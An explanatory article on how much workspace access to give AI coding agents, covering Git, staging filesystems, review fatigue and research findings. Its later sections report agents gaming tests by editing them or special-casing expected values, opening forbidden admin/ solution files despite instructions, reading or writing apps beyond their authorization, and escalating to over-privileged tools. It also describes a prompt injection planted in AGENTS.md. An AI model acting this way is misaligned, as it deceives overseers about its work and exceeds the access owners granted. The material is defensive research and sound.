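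Experienced users had already partly moved away from approval prompts. Anthropic found that they approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Interrupting requires someone to be watching and to notice a problem soon enough, and 103 seconds leaves little time for that.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun using other models to do some of the reviewing. According to Anthropic, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start by default in auto mode, where a separate model reviews actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. It catches about 83% of cases in which Claude does more than the user wanted. Codex has an optional reviewer that can block destructive actions, but OpenAI says it reviews only actions that would need approval anyway. Actions inside the sandbox get no extra review, so the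 reviewer would not catch a mistaken deletion inside the workspace.

### Why Codex looks for version control

When Codex starts, it checks whether the folder is under version control. If it is, OpenAI recommends `workspace-write`, with approval prompts for anything beyond the workspace. For other folders, it recommends `read-only`. This makes sense because `workspace-write` lets the agent change or delete any ordinary project file without asking, and in a Git project the owner can inspect each change and return to the last commit.

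Git protects less than people tend to assume, though. It restores only committed work, so an afternoon's uncommitted changes can still be lost. Zhong and colleagues point out that it also doesn't cover files outside the repository or files the project excludes from tracking, which often include large data files and files with passwords. Their system, YoloFS, therefore holds back an agent's changes in the filesystem until the user accepts them. Git also keeps its history in a folder on the same disk, `.git`, and an agent that can write to that folder can destroy the history. The developer who lost 48,218 files was using Git, but the script damaged the history too.

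Codex's read-only `.git` therefore keeps the committed versions intact while the agent works on the current ones, in addition to defending against hooks. A recent copy on a remote server protects against the remaining cases, such as a command that runs outside the sandbox. The agent should not hold credentials that let it overwrite or delete that copy.

The invoice owner who wants the files renamed by date can meet these conditions in a few minutes. Running `git init`, `git add .` and `git commit` in the folder records all two hundred invoices, and a backup on another disk protects against losing the folder itself. Codex will then recommend write access. After the renaming, running `git add -A` and then `git status` shows each old name next to the new one, along with any invoices the agent changed or deleted.

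## Writing to a copy and accepting the changes later

Committing the invoices to Git lets the owner repair a mistake after the agent has made it in the real folder. With staging, the agent gets full write access to a copy, where it can edit, delete and run tests, and its changes reach the real folder only if someone accepts them.

The simplest way to make the copy is `cp -r invoices invoices-copy`, which is good enough for two hundred text files. With a large project, copying takes time and disk space for many files the agent will never touch. Afterwards, the owner has to work out what the agent changed and copy those changes back to the original folder, which may have changed in the meantime.

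### OpenClaw's private Git checkouts

For a sandboxed coding session, OpenClaw keeps two working copies separate from the owner's. One is a Git worktree on the host, which is an extra working folder attached to the same repository. The other is a private checkout inside the sandbox, where the agent works. According to OpenClaw's *Managed worktrees*, the worktree holds the authoritative version of the accepted changes. Only Docker and Podman sandboxes support this arrangement. Other sandbox types report an error instead of running the session on the host.

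The private checkout omits the other branches, the credential helpers, the repository's shared Git settings and the files that Git ignores. For the totals project, the agent gets `totals.py` and its tests but not an ignored `.env` file. If the owner adds a file to the worktree later, it enters the checkout only after `git add`. Installed packages are also missing because Git ignores them, so on some filesystems OpenClaw installs a project's JavaScript packages once in a disposable sandbox and clones the result for each session.

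To bring changes back, OpenClaw pauses the containers that use the checkout, applies the agent's changes to the worktree and resumes the containers. It records pending results in a database so it can finish the job after a restart. Each changed file may be at most 64 MiB. Apparently nobody has to approve the changes before OpenClaw applies them. A separate action on the host then publishes the work to GitHub without copying the host's credentials into the sandbox. The owner decides there whether to merge it. Anyone who runs the worktree's code on the host before that decision is running code that nobody has reviewed.

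If the owner corrects `amount` in the worktree while the agent is rewriting the same function, OpenClaw keeps both versions and transfers nothing more until someone resolves the conflict. The `refresh_base` action merges colleagues' changes to the main project into the session and lists the conflicting files. After resolving these conflicts, the agent repeats the action with `conflictsResolved: true` and the ID of the merged commit. OpenClaw won't finish while conflict markers remain in a text file, but it can't verify that the resolution is correct, so the tests have to run again.

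Work waiting in a worktree can be lost. OpenClaw normally takes a snapshot before it removes a worktree, but once the number of worktrees reaches a limit (4,096 by default), it may delete an old one even if the snapshot fails.

### Why a separate branch is not a security boundary

A new Git branch doesn't provide this kind of separation, although people often tell agents to work on one for that reason. A branch is a name that points to a commit. It determines where the next commit goes and doesn't limit which files a program can write. If the whole repository is writable, an agent on the branch `fix-amount` can switch to `main`, rewrite or delete it, change Git's settings or install a hook. The branches also share one working folder, so when the agent switches branches, the owner's files change too.

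Worktrees solve only the shared-folder problem. Each has its own copy of the files, but all share the same `.git` data, as OpenAI's *Worktrees* explains. An agent that can write to that data from one worktree can damage the history for all of them.

The mount determines what the agent can reach. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* says that Git doesn't work inside a sandbox that mounts only a worktree's folder, because the directory that the worktree's `.git` file points to isn't mounted. The agent can edit the files but can't commit or access the history.

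Docker has since replaced the `--branch` option in its sandboxes with `--clone`. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the sandbox mounts the repository read-only, and the agent works in a private clone inside a virtual machine. The owner runs `git fetch` to collect the agent's commits, inspects them with `git diff` and merges the ones worth keeping. A fetch transfers commits but not hooks, so a hook the agent planted in its clone stays there.

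However, the read-only mount covers the whole folder, including ignored files, so the agent can still read `.env`. OpenClaw's checkout is safer for a project with secrets in its folder.

### OverlayFS

OverlayFS, part of the Linux kernel, doesn't need Git and copies a file only when a program is about to change it. Brown, in *Overlay Filesystem*, describes how it combines two directory trees, a lower one that can be read-only and an upper one that is writable:

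```sh
mount -t overlay overlay \
  -o lowerdir=/invoices,upperdir=/changes,workdir=/work /merged
```

The sandbox shows the agent only `/merged`, which at first looks the same as `/invoices`. Until a program opens an invoice for writing, reads go to the original. The first time a program does so, the kernel copies the whole file into `/changes`, even if the program then changes nothing, and later reads and writes go to the copy. The kernel also needs `/work`, an empty directory on the same filesystem as `/changes`.

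Because the kernel can't delete anything from the lower tree, it records a deletion by putting a marker called a whiteout in `/changes`, under the deleted file's name. `/merged` then no longer shows that file. Several agents can share one lower tree if each has its own upper tree.

To reject the work, the owner unmounts `/merged` and deletes `/changes`. Accepting it is harder because OverlayFS has no commit command. Someone has to copy the changed files into `/invoices` and turn each whiteout into a real deletion, or use a tool that does this.

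### One edit, one deletion and one rename

Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS, their staging system, to cover the computer's entire filesystem, so it also stages changes to the home directory.

Suppose the agent adds the missing total to `0312.txt`, deletes a duplicate invoice, `0313.txt`, and renames `0314.txt` to `2026-03-14.txt`.

| Action | OverlayFS | YoloFS |
|---|---|---|
| Edit `0312.txt` | copies the file to the upper tree and changes the copy | copies the file to a separate store and changes the copy |
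| Delete `0313.txt` | adds a whiteout | records that the path is now empty |
| Rename `0314.txt` | copies the file to the upper tree under the new name and adds a whiteout for the old one | records that the new name leads to the original file |

YoloFS keeps these records in what Zhong and colleagues call an override tree, a map in the kernel's memory from each changed path to its current contents. After the three actions it looks like this:

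```text
0312.txt        -> staged file 1
0313.txt        -> nothing
0314.txt        -> nothing
2026-03-14.txt  -> original 0314.txt
```

When the agent lists the folder, it sees `0312.txt` with its new total and the invoice under its new name. All three originals are still on the disk, unchanged. A rename copies no data, which matters a lot for a large file such as a 50 GB video.

YoloFS also appends every change to a journal on disk. When the owner runs `yolo review`, the program replays the journal and shows one modified file, one deleted file and one renamed file. `yolo commit` replaces the old `0312.txt` with staged file 1, deletes `0313.txt` and renames `0314.txt`. `yolo abort` discards all the staged changes. The agent can't commit its own work, because the kernel detects processes running inside the staged filesystem and rejects the request.

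### A snapshot after each command

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If a script meant to rename invoices empties fifty of them, the agent can see this at once and return to the previous snapshot. This keeps the agent's earlier work, which would be lost if the owner aborted the whole session.

A snapshot is only a marker in the journal. If the agent later writes to a file that was staged before the marker, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. To return to a snapshot, YoloFS replays the relevant parts of the journal and builds a new override tree. It keeps the abandoned changes so the owner can see what went wrong and the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake.

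OverlayFS can imitate this by freezing the upper tree after each command and adding another on top. But each new layer slows file lookups, and in tests by Zhong and colleagues, OverlayFS failed after about 50 snapshots.

### Permission requests for paths

Reading a password can't be reversed by any snapshot, so YoloFS has to stop such a read before it happens. Each path has one of five policies:

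| Policy | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | yes | yes, staged |
| `write-ask` | yes | asks the user |
| `read-only` | yes | no |
| `ask` | asks the user | asks the user |
| `deny` | no | no |

A path without its own policy inherits the policy of the nearest folder above it. If a build script tries to read `~/.ssh/id_rsa` and the policy is `ask`, the kernel pauses the script and the user sees the path and the kind of access. The user can answer for that one request or set a rule for future ones, and if nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access. Like a read-only mount, a rule applies no matter which command tries to open the file.

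Docker, bubblewrap and Landlock can't pause a command to ask the user, and only apply the policy already in force.

### Eleven commands with hidden side effects

To test YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small projects in which an ordinary command secretly does damage, such as a code formatter that deletes documentation or a style checker that deletes source files. The harmful code is visible in a short script in three projects, hidden behind a Makefile or a longer chain of scripts in five, and inside a compiled program without source code in three. They asked Claude Code to run each command with and without YoloFS, and gave it no hint to look for damage.

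Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects. In the eleventh, it decompiled the program first and asked the user what to do. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and went back to the earlier snapshot in 8 projects. In the remaining 3, it accepted the damage as part of the job. In one of these, a deployment script had deleted the source folder after copying it elsewhere, and in the other two, commands had overwritten settings files with plausible values. The original files were safe in all 11 projects because YoloFS was still holding the changes for review.

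In every project, OpenAI's Codex asked the user whether to run the command outside its sandbox. The researchers counted this as neither a success nor a failure because the prompt showed the command but not its effects.

The result is good evidence that agents can use a list of changed files, since the same model with the same instructions did much better when it had one. But 8 in 11 is probably too high for real work. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot, whereas a real build may change thousands of files. The experiment also did not have people review the other three cases, and a settings file that looked right to Claude might look right to its owner too.

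### 112 routine tasks

A second test measured how often each product interrupts the user. Each of its 112 tasks involved a single file operation, such as copying or deleting a file, inside the project, outside it or through a symbolic link. A program simulated the user and approved every request, choosing "don't ask again" where it could.

| | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
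| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions without reducing its success rate, and it needed no interruptions inside the project. Codex interrupted just as rarely, but it often had to run a command twice, first inside its sandbox and then outside. The count of interruptions leaves out the review before a commit, which YoloFS requires and the other products don't. One review at the end may be less work than many prompts, but the test didn't measure that.

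### Overhead and limits

YoloFS reads and writes large files about as fast as ext4, the standard Linux filesystem underneath it. Its permission checks slow most operations very little, and they slow looking up a file's details by 4%. In a realistic test with repeated edits and builds of the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was the 3.5 seconds YoloFS took to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS.

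*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) introduced a similar research filesystem, BranchFS, that lets several agents try different solutions in parallel and keeps the first one committed. The paper reports that creating a branch takes less than 350 microseconds, but file operations afterwards can evidently be slow. In the kernel test by Zhong and colleagues, BranchFS added over two minutes to a 20-second build and then failed because of a bug.

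YoloFS runs only on Linux, as a kernel module for versions 6.8 and 7.0. It also doesn't resolve conflicts between sessions, so if two agents stage different changes to `totals.py`, another system has to combine them.

*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a staging system for macOS and Linux that uses a three-way merge to apply the agent's changes to the original files. At commit, it compares the file as it was when the agent started, the agent's version and the current original. If only the agent has changed the file, the agent's version replaces the original. If both have changed, the system combines edits to different lines and reports a conflict where edits overlap.

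A merge can break a program even when no edited lines overlap. For example, if the owner renames `amount` to `parse_amount` while the agent adds a call to `amount` in another file, the new call fails after the merge. To catch this, Aegis OS can run the project's tests on the merged result before it changes any original file. In Zhao's evaluation, this caught all 10 such conflicts, but it only works if a test covers the problem.

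### Disclosures and remote actions

Rejecting staged changes restores the files, but it can't undo the upload of an invoice. YoloFS can block the agent from reading a file but doesn't control what the agent sends over the network, so the network limits described for read-only access are just as necessary here.

The same goes for changes on other computers. Suppose the agent corrects the totals in its copy and emails them to the suppliers, and the owner then rejects the corrections. The suppliers now have totals that don't match the ones in the owner's folder.

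In Docker's clone mode, an agent may be able to change the project on GitHub before the owner has reviewed anything, even though the owner's folder remains untouched. Docker copies the addresses of the project's remote repositories into the sandbox so that the agent can push its work to GitHub directly. By default, it also lets programs in the sandbox log in with the owner's SSH keys, without revealing the keys themselves. The agent can therefore push to the project if a loaded key has write access to it. An owner who wants to review the work first can prevent this by turning off SSH forwarding, giving the sandbox no other GitHub login and pushing from the host.

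### Who reads the changes

Once the owner accepts a change, it has the same effect as if the agent had written directly to the original, including through any hook or build script that runs later. The protection therefore depends on the owner's review, and there is a fair amount of evidence that people review badly.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. This looks more like fading attention than a response to better code, because reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But the agents' code may have improved over those months, which would justify more approvals, and the study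 did not measure its quality.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. During a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each received one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real owner, and Anthropic was making the case for its automatic reviewer, but 13.6% is still very low.

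Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. People may consider one substantial decision more carefully than many small ones, which would favor a single review at the end. But a plan is usually much shorter than the resulting changes. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looks plausible.

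Software can do part of the review. Aegis OS runs special checks on Git hooks, CI files and build scripts at commit. For office files, *StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lists changes to a spreadsheet by row and cell and lets the agent inspect its own changes before handing them over. On 57 editing tasks, this raised the average scores of three models by 2.5 to 8.5 points. The sample is small, and a list of changes doesn't prove that they are correct, but the check takes none of the owner's time.

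The owner can also keep each review small by giving the agent one job at a time and accepting or rejecting the changes before starting the next. A request to rename the invoices should produce two hundred renames and no edits, so even one modified file is reason to stop and look. That file is much easier to miss if the same session also corrects totals and removes duplicates.

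## What experiments show about narrower access

Narrower access can prevent harm, but it can also keep an agent from finishing its work. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured both effects by giving coding agents three levels of access to a project's test files: hidden, read-only and writable. (Ziqian Zhong, who led this work, is not the Zhong who led the work on YoloFS.)

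### Tests that no honest solution can pass

The researchers took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected result. In the invoice project, this would be like requiring `amount("1200.00")` to return 1300. In the "conflicting" version, they added a check requiring a different result for the same input, so no ordinary function can pass both checks.

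The instructions told the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was flawed. An agent that passed a task had therefore broken its instructions, so its cheating rate is the share of tasks it passed.

The access experiment used tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software. Cheating was common when models could edit the tests. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks, and the table gives rates for the conflicting tasks.

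| Access to the tests | Cheating on impossible tasks | Success on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Writable | GPT-5 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, o3 49% | 83% on average across the models |
| Read-only | lower, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | better than with hidden tests |
| Hidden | near zero | reduced |

Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the agents solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks, probably because tests often specify details that the task description leaves open. Making the tests read-only restored the lost performance and still prevented some of the cheating.

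### Why read-only tests still allow cheating

An agent can pass the false invoice test without touching the test file:

```python
def amount(text):
    if text == "1200.00":
        return 1300.0
    return float(text)
```

This is called special-casing. The agent has to read the test to learn the number 1300 and then write to `totals.py`, and any honest fix needs the same write access. Two rarer tricks also change only the source code. The agent can return an object that counts as equal to everything, or write a function that counts its calls and gives a different answer the second time.

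The benefit of read-only tests depends on how a model tends to cheat. On the conflicting tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, so read-only tests removed their main method. GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating across all four methods.

In this experiment, "read-only" meant that the researchers restored any edited tests before scoring. A read-only mount would block the edit while the agent was still working, and the agent might then special-case the tests. The experiment may therefore overstate how much cheating a mount would prevent.

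When agents were allowed, but not required, to end a task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini recommend hiding tests or making them read-only where feasible. An owner can combine the two by making most tests read-only and keeping a few outside the workspace to run at the end. Code that special-cases the visible tests would probably fail the hidden ones.

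### The same tasks with newer models

All eight models in that experiment came out in 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Three groups have since run other models on ImpossibleBench tasks, but none compared levels of access to the tests.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four models in the summer of 2026. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models, and *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude models in November.

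| Study | Model | Cheating rate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 | 78–100% | described as hard-coding |
| Bobadilla and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, Mistral Large 3 | 12% (49 of 400 runs) | 16 edited tests, 33 fitted the code to them |
| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.7% | all special-casing |
| Ghosh | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8% | all special-casing |
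| Ghosh | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7% | all special-casing |

The rates vary too much to show a trend. The studies used different models and setups, and prompt wording alone can change the result. In the original experiments, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks from 92% to 1%.

Read-only tests would have prevented none of the cheating in Ghosh's runs. The agents were free to edit the tests, but no cheating run left an edited test behind. In the runs by Bobadilla and colleagues, read-only tests could have blocked at most 16 of the 49 cheats. Qwen edited the tests in 13 of its 18 cheats, while Mistral fitted its code to the tests in 28 of its 31.

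Read-only tests can also block a legitimate repair. In four of the tasks where Bobadilla and colleagues recorded cheating, the test file was too broken to run, so the agent may have been right to change it. With a read-only mount, the agent would have had to ask the owner.

Making tests read-only still protects them from accidental damage, but it looks like a weaker defense against cheating by the newer models than by Claude Opus 4.1.

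### Files protected only by an instruction

Hiding a file works only if something stops the agent from opening it. In their main experiment, Roth and colleagues placed the solution and the tests in a readable folder called `admin/`, with a note explaining that the files were for checking the benchmark. They gave five models the same 89 terminal and coding tasks under five versions of the prompt. A monitor recorded each time an agent opened one of the planted files.

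| Instruction in the prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| A general warning to avoid unintended solutions | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| "Don't read the content of admin/." | 0% | 16.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol followed the explicit instruction not to read the files, but Gemini still opened them in about one run in six. In one run, GLM-5.2 executed the solution and test scripts, then reasoned that the instruction prohibited only reading them.

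The agents in these experiments could ignore their instructions, and an owner can't know in advance which models will comply, so a file that an agent must not see needs an enforced access limit. An owner who doesn't know which files an agent might wrongly open can realistically give only a general warning, which was much less reliable than naming the folder.

Other experiments also suggest that agents with loose limits overstep mostly by reading. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents in business settings stay within their authorization, attributes about 95% of the harm caused by Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 to unauthorized reading. In one condition of *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), the agent read from an app it had not been given in 76.4% of runs and wrote to one in 23.9%. In most of those writes, the agent sent or created something, often a message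 to the person who had asked for the work.

These experiments involved business records and apps rather than workspaces, but they are relevant to the choice between `none` and `ro`. A read-only mode would prevent some of this overreach but still allow most of it.

### Showing agents how powerful their tools are

An agent might stay within narrower limits if it knew which of its tools were most powerful. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight models, using the 544 scenarios in the existing benchmark ToolPrivBench.

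Each scenario offers six tools, and any of them can complete the task. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent can use three ordinary personnel tools or three more powerful ones, such as one that edits the employee database directly. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, but a second call succeeds, so an agent never needs the powerful tools.

The researchers added a label to each tool's description, such as "[Privilege: write, cost 3/10]". They also tried an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error, as well as the two together. Nothing prevented an agent from using any of the six tools. The largest effect of the labels was on Qwen3.5-397B:

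| What the researchers added | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the share of runs that turned to a powerful tool too early, but barely increased the share that avoided one. In one scenario without labels, Qwen3.5-397B tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful tool. With labels, it tried each of the three ordinary tools once, then switched to the same powerful tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

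Labels giving each tool's response time did not reduce early use of powerful tools in any model, so the effect of privilege labels came from the information about privilege, not just the extra text. Fewer risky calls can also mean less work done. With privilege labels, Llama-3.1-8B used powerful tools less often, but its completion rate fell from 82.0% to 45.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used powerful tools under any condition, but it often gave up after three errors and, in the condition with no additions, completed only 19.9% of the scenarios.

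Tool errors caused most of the escalation, at least in the two smaller Qwen models. These models chose a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios when every tool worked the first time, but turned to one too early in 56.6% and 63.4% when tools returned errors.

This matters for a read-only workspace because a refused write is also an error. An agent that sees "Read-only file system" may look for a stronger tool, such as OpenClaw's elevated mode. The benchmark used temporary outages rather than refusals, so the rates may differ, but an operator who sets `ro` should block access to such tools in advance. A label saying that the workspace is read-only could spare the agent some failed attempts, but it can't replace the mount.

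### Training a model to use less authority

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) tried to change the model itself. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters, on 1,500 tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts and penalizes bad ones.

For every action, a program outside the model scored six kinds of authority from 0 to 1: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting a broad area and leaving lasting changes. It scored the command before running it and the effects afterwards, and kept the higher score. For each kind of authority, the excess is

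*e* = max(*u* − *r*, 0),

where *u* is the highest score during the task and *r* is the level that the task reasonably requires. An agent asked to total the invoices needs no authority to change them, so *r* for changing data is 0. If it fills in a missing total and the program scores that action 0.5, the excess is 0.5. Renaming the invoices has a higher *r*, and the same score might involve no excess at all.

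The researchers counted a run as a safe success if the agent completed the task, gathered enough evidence, left the data in the right state and used no reportable excess authority. They compared the original and trained models on 500 new tasks, with 2,896 runs each.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 64.36% | 98.48% |
| Task completed, but with excess authority | 4.56% | 0.79% |

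The trained model had 988 more safe successes, mostly because it completed more tasks. That accounts for 879 of them, and the other 109 reflect a large drop in runs with excess authority, from 132 to 23. This drop shows that restraint need not make an agent less useful.

The headline figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of 206 tasks, that run reached 97.63% safe success, compared with 61.65% for the original model. The other two runs reached about 86%. The researchers also wrote the test tasks for the same environment as the training tasks.

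On ToolPrivBench, a benchmark developed by others, training made no measurable difference under the default prompt. The model used needlessly powerful tools in 45.2% of scenarios before training and 45.0% after. With an instruction to use less privilege, the rates were 41.2% before and 37.9% after. Training on 400 more tasks, half modeled on the benchmark's style, lowered the rate under the default prompt to 38.05%. The model apparently learned habits that carry over only partly to unfamiliar tools.

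Both models worked behind the same external controls, so the improvement reflects a change in the model's behavior. Such training should lead an agent with a writable workspace to make fewer unnecessary changes, but the access mode would still permit them. Even in familiar environments, about one run in 127 completed its task with excess authority. Tu and Tu present the training as a supplement to permission checks and sandboxes.

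### Removing one permission and running the task again

Coding agents often read a file of project instructions, such as `AGENTS.md`, before starting work. An attacker can edit this file to add a step unrelated to the user's request. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that detects such steps by checking whether the agent can do the job without the access they require.

In their example, a developer asks an agent to rename the function `calculateTotal` to `calculate_total`. The project's instructions also tell it to upload an archive to another computer first. Aletheia's test works as follows:

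1. A language model translates the upload instruction into three permissions: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the other computer.
2. The agent does the job in a sandbox that grants all three.
3. The agent starts again from the original project in a sandbox that lacks one permission. It still sees the upload instruction.
4. Aletheia runs the same tests on both results. If both pass, the task did not need the missing permission, and Aletheia flags the instructions as suspicious.

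The system repeats steps 3 and 4 for each remaining permission, so *n* permissions require *n* + 1 runs. It also checks that each restricted sandbox allows less, because removing permission to read one file is not a useful test if the agent can still read the whole folder.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the evaluation and 3 of the 85 harmless ones. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. Unlike the labels and the training, the test used a sandbox that blocked the access regardless of what the agent tried.

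The detection rate probably overstates how well the method works, because the test paired every file with the same small renaming task and the same model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function almost never requires an upload, so an instruction to publish a finished package could be legitimate and still look suspicious in this test. Shi and colleagues therefore treat a flag as evidence of unnecessary access, not of malice.

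The experiment also provides little direct evidence about `ro` and `rw`, because the agent could write to the project in every run. But an owner could use the same method to choose between them. To find out whether an invoice report needs write access, the owner can run the job twice on fresh copies of the folder, once in each mode, and check both reports. If both are correct, `ro` is enough for that job.

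A failure under `ro` would prove less, since the agent may have chosen a bad plan. Permissions can also substitute for each other. If either of two editing tools can do the job, removing only one won't stop the agent, but removing both will.

### Permissions for one task at a time

Running every job twice is impractical for an office that gives an agent hundreds of different requests. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) evaluates a system that uses the request to predict which permissions the agent will need before it starts.

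The test data consist of 600 written requests in an invented company with six departments. Each request has a list of the permissions it needs, chosen from 15, such as reading a database or sending outside email. The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

- The department's role allows it.
- A classifier, a small language model trained on 500 of the requests, predicts that the task needs it.
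- It does not form a prohibited combination with another permission, such as database access together with web requests in most departments.

Noyan weighted each of the 15 permissions 3, 2 or 1 by risk, so granting all of them gives a total exposure of 31 points. On 100 held-out test requests, the system removed an average of 26.15 of those points, or 84.4%. Department roles alone removed 27.9%, which suggests that permissions based on job title leave an agent with far more access than most of its tasks need.

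The classifier alone withheld at least one necessary permission from 21% of requests, and adding the department roles raised this to 23%. An agent would have to ask for more access or fail on those tasks. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should wrongly restrict no more than 10% of requests, and no version met that limit. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the classifier instead, 11% of requests were wrongly restricted at the standard setting, but more unnecessary access was granted.

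The list of prohibited combinations added no measurable protection beyond the classifier's. When Noyan removed the classifier to test the list as a backup, the list reduced exposure by 11.5–13.6% in three departments but blocked 6–31% of their legitimate tasks.

The 84.4% counts permissions the system removed, including necessary ones it removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The figure does not measure blocked attacks or other misuse, because Noyan did not run an agent, enforce the permissions or include malicious requests.

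The design could still work for workspace modes. A harness could give the agent `ro` for a question about March and `rw` for a request to rename the invoices, and the operating system would enforce the choice. The results suggest that the harness should offer an easy way to ask for more access, because wrong predictions may be fairly common. An attacker who can alter the request could also trick the classifier into granting too much access, so the harness should base its choice only on what the user wrote.

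Better prediction would not solve every problem. The permission to read databases accounted for about a third of the remaining unnecessary risk, which Noyan attributes to the permission covering both harmless and sensitive data. The `ro` mode has the same weakness when a folder holds both invoices and passwords.

### No direct comparison of the three modes

No published study appears to compare `none`, `ro` and `rw` across different types of task. *ImpossibleBench* comes closest, but it varied access only to test files and only in programming tasks. The YoloFS experiments let agents write, but varied when their changes reached the real files.

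*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) assigns a minimum set of tools to each of several types of task. Summarizing and file-reading tasks get tools for reading files but not for changing them, while coding tasks also get `write` and `edit`. In about 12% of sessions, the system could not reliably infer the goal and fell back on reading and search tools. These sets are part of the system's design, so they do not show how much worse an agent performs with fewer tools or how much harm the restriction prevents.

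A direct comparison would run the same agent on each of a set of support tickets, invoice analyses and bug fixes under all three modes, and would need to count unfinished tasks as well as damaged and leaked files. Some files should contain injected instructions to upload data, because without them the experiment could easily miss the main difference in risk between `none` and `ro`.

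## Choosing a mode for a task

In the absence of a direct comparison, an owner can usually find a sensible mode by answering five questions about the task:

1. Does the task need files from the workspace? If not, choose `none`. If a few files are enough, attach copies and still choose `none`.
2. Do the original files have to change? If not, choose `ro` and give the agent a separate place for its output.
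3. Can the changes go to a copy first? If so, let the agent write to the copy and review the result. If not, the task needs `rw`.
4. What could the agent disclose? Every mode that permits reading carries this risk. Move secrets out of the folder, mount as little as possible and turn off the network. If the remaining files are still too sensitive, go back to `none` or keep the agent off the job.
5. Can someone undo the damage? Before granting `rw`, commit the files and make a backup that the agent can't reach. If that is impossible, ask the agent for a patch and apply it by hand.

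Mei Davis's support ticket needs no files, so `none` is enough. Calculating the March totals requires reading the invoices but not changing them, so `ro` fits. Fixing `amount` requires changing `totals.py`, but the agent can keep the new version in a private checkout until the owner has read it. Renaming two hundred invoices is simple enough to do in the real folder under `rw`, once the old versions are saved in Git and a backup.

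*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends a similar division for software work. Agents get read-only access for browsing code and analyzing logs, and write access in an isolated workspace for patching and testing. Actions in a further tier, such as deploying, publishing packages and rewriting Git history, always require a person's approval. No workspace mode can replace that approval, because many of these actions take effect on other computers.

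### Putting numbers on the choice

Some cases are close, for example when write access would help a little and also risk a little. The trade-off for a mode *m* is then

*V*(*m*) = *s*(*m*)*B* − Σₖ *q*(*m*,*k*)*L*(*k*).

Here *s*(*m*) is the chance that the agent completes the task in mode *m*, and *B* is the benefit if it does. For each kind of harm *k*, *q*(*m*,*k*) is the chance that it happens in that mode, and *L*(*k*) is the loss if it does. The sum is the expected loss.

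Write access beats read-only access when *V*(`rw`) is greater than *V*(`ro`). Moving the benefits to one side and the losses to the other gives

[*s*(`rw`) − *s*(`ro`)]*B* > Σₖ [*q*(`rw`,*k*) − *q*(`ro`,*k*)]*L*(*k*).

In words, the extra chance of success, multiplied by the benefit, has to exceed the added expected loss.

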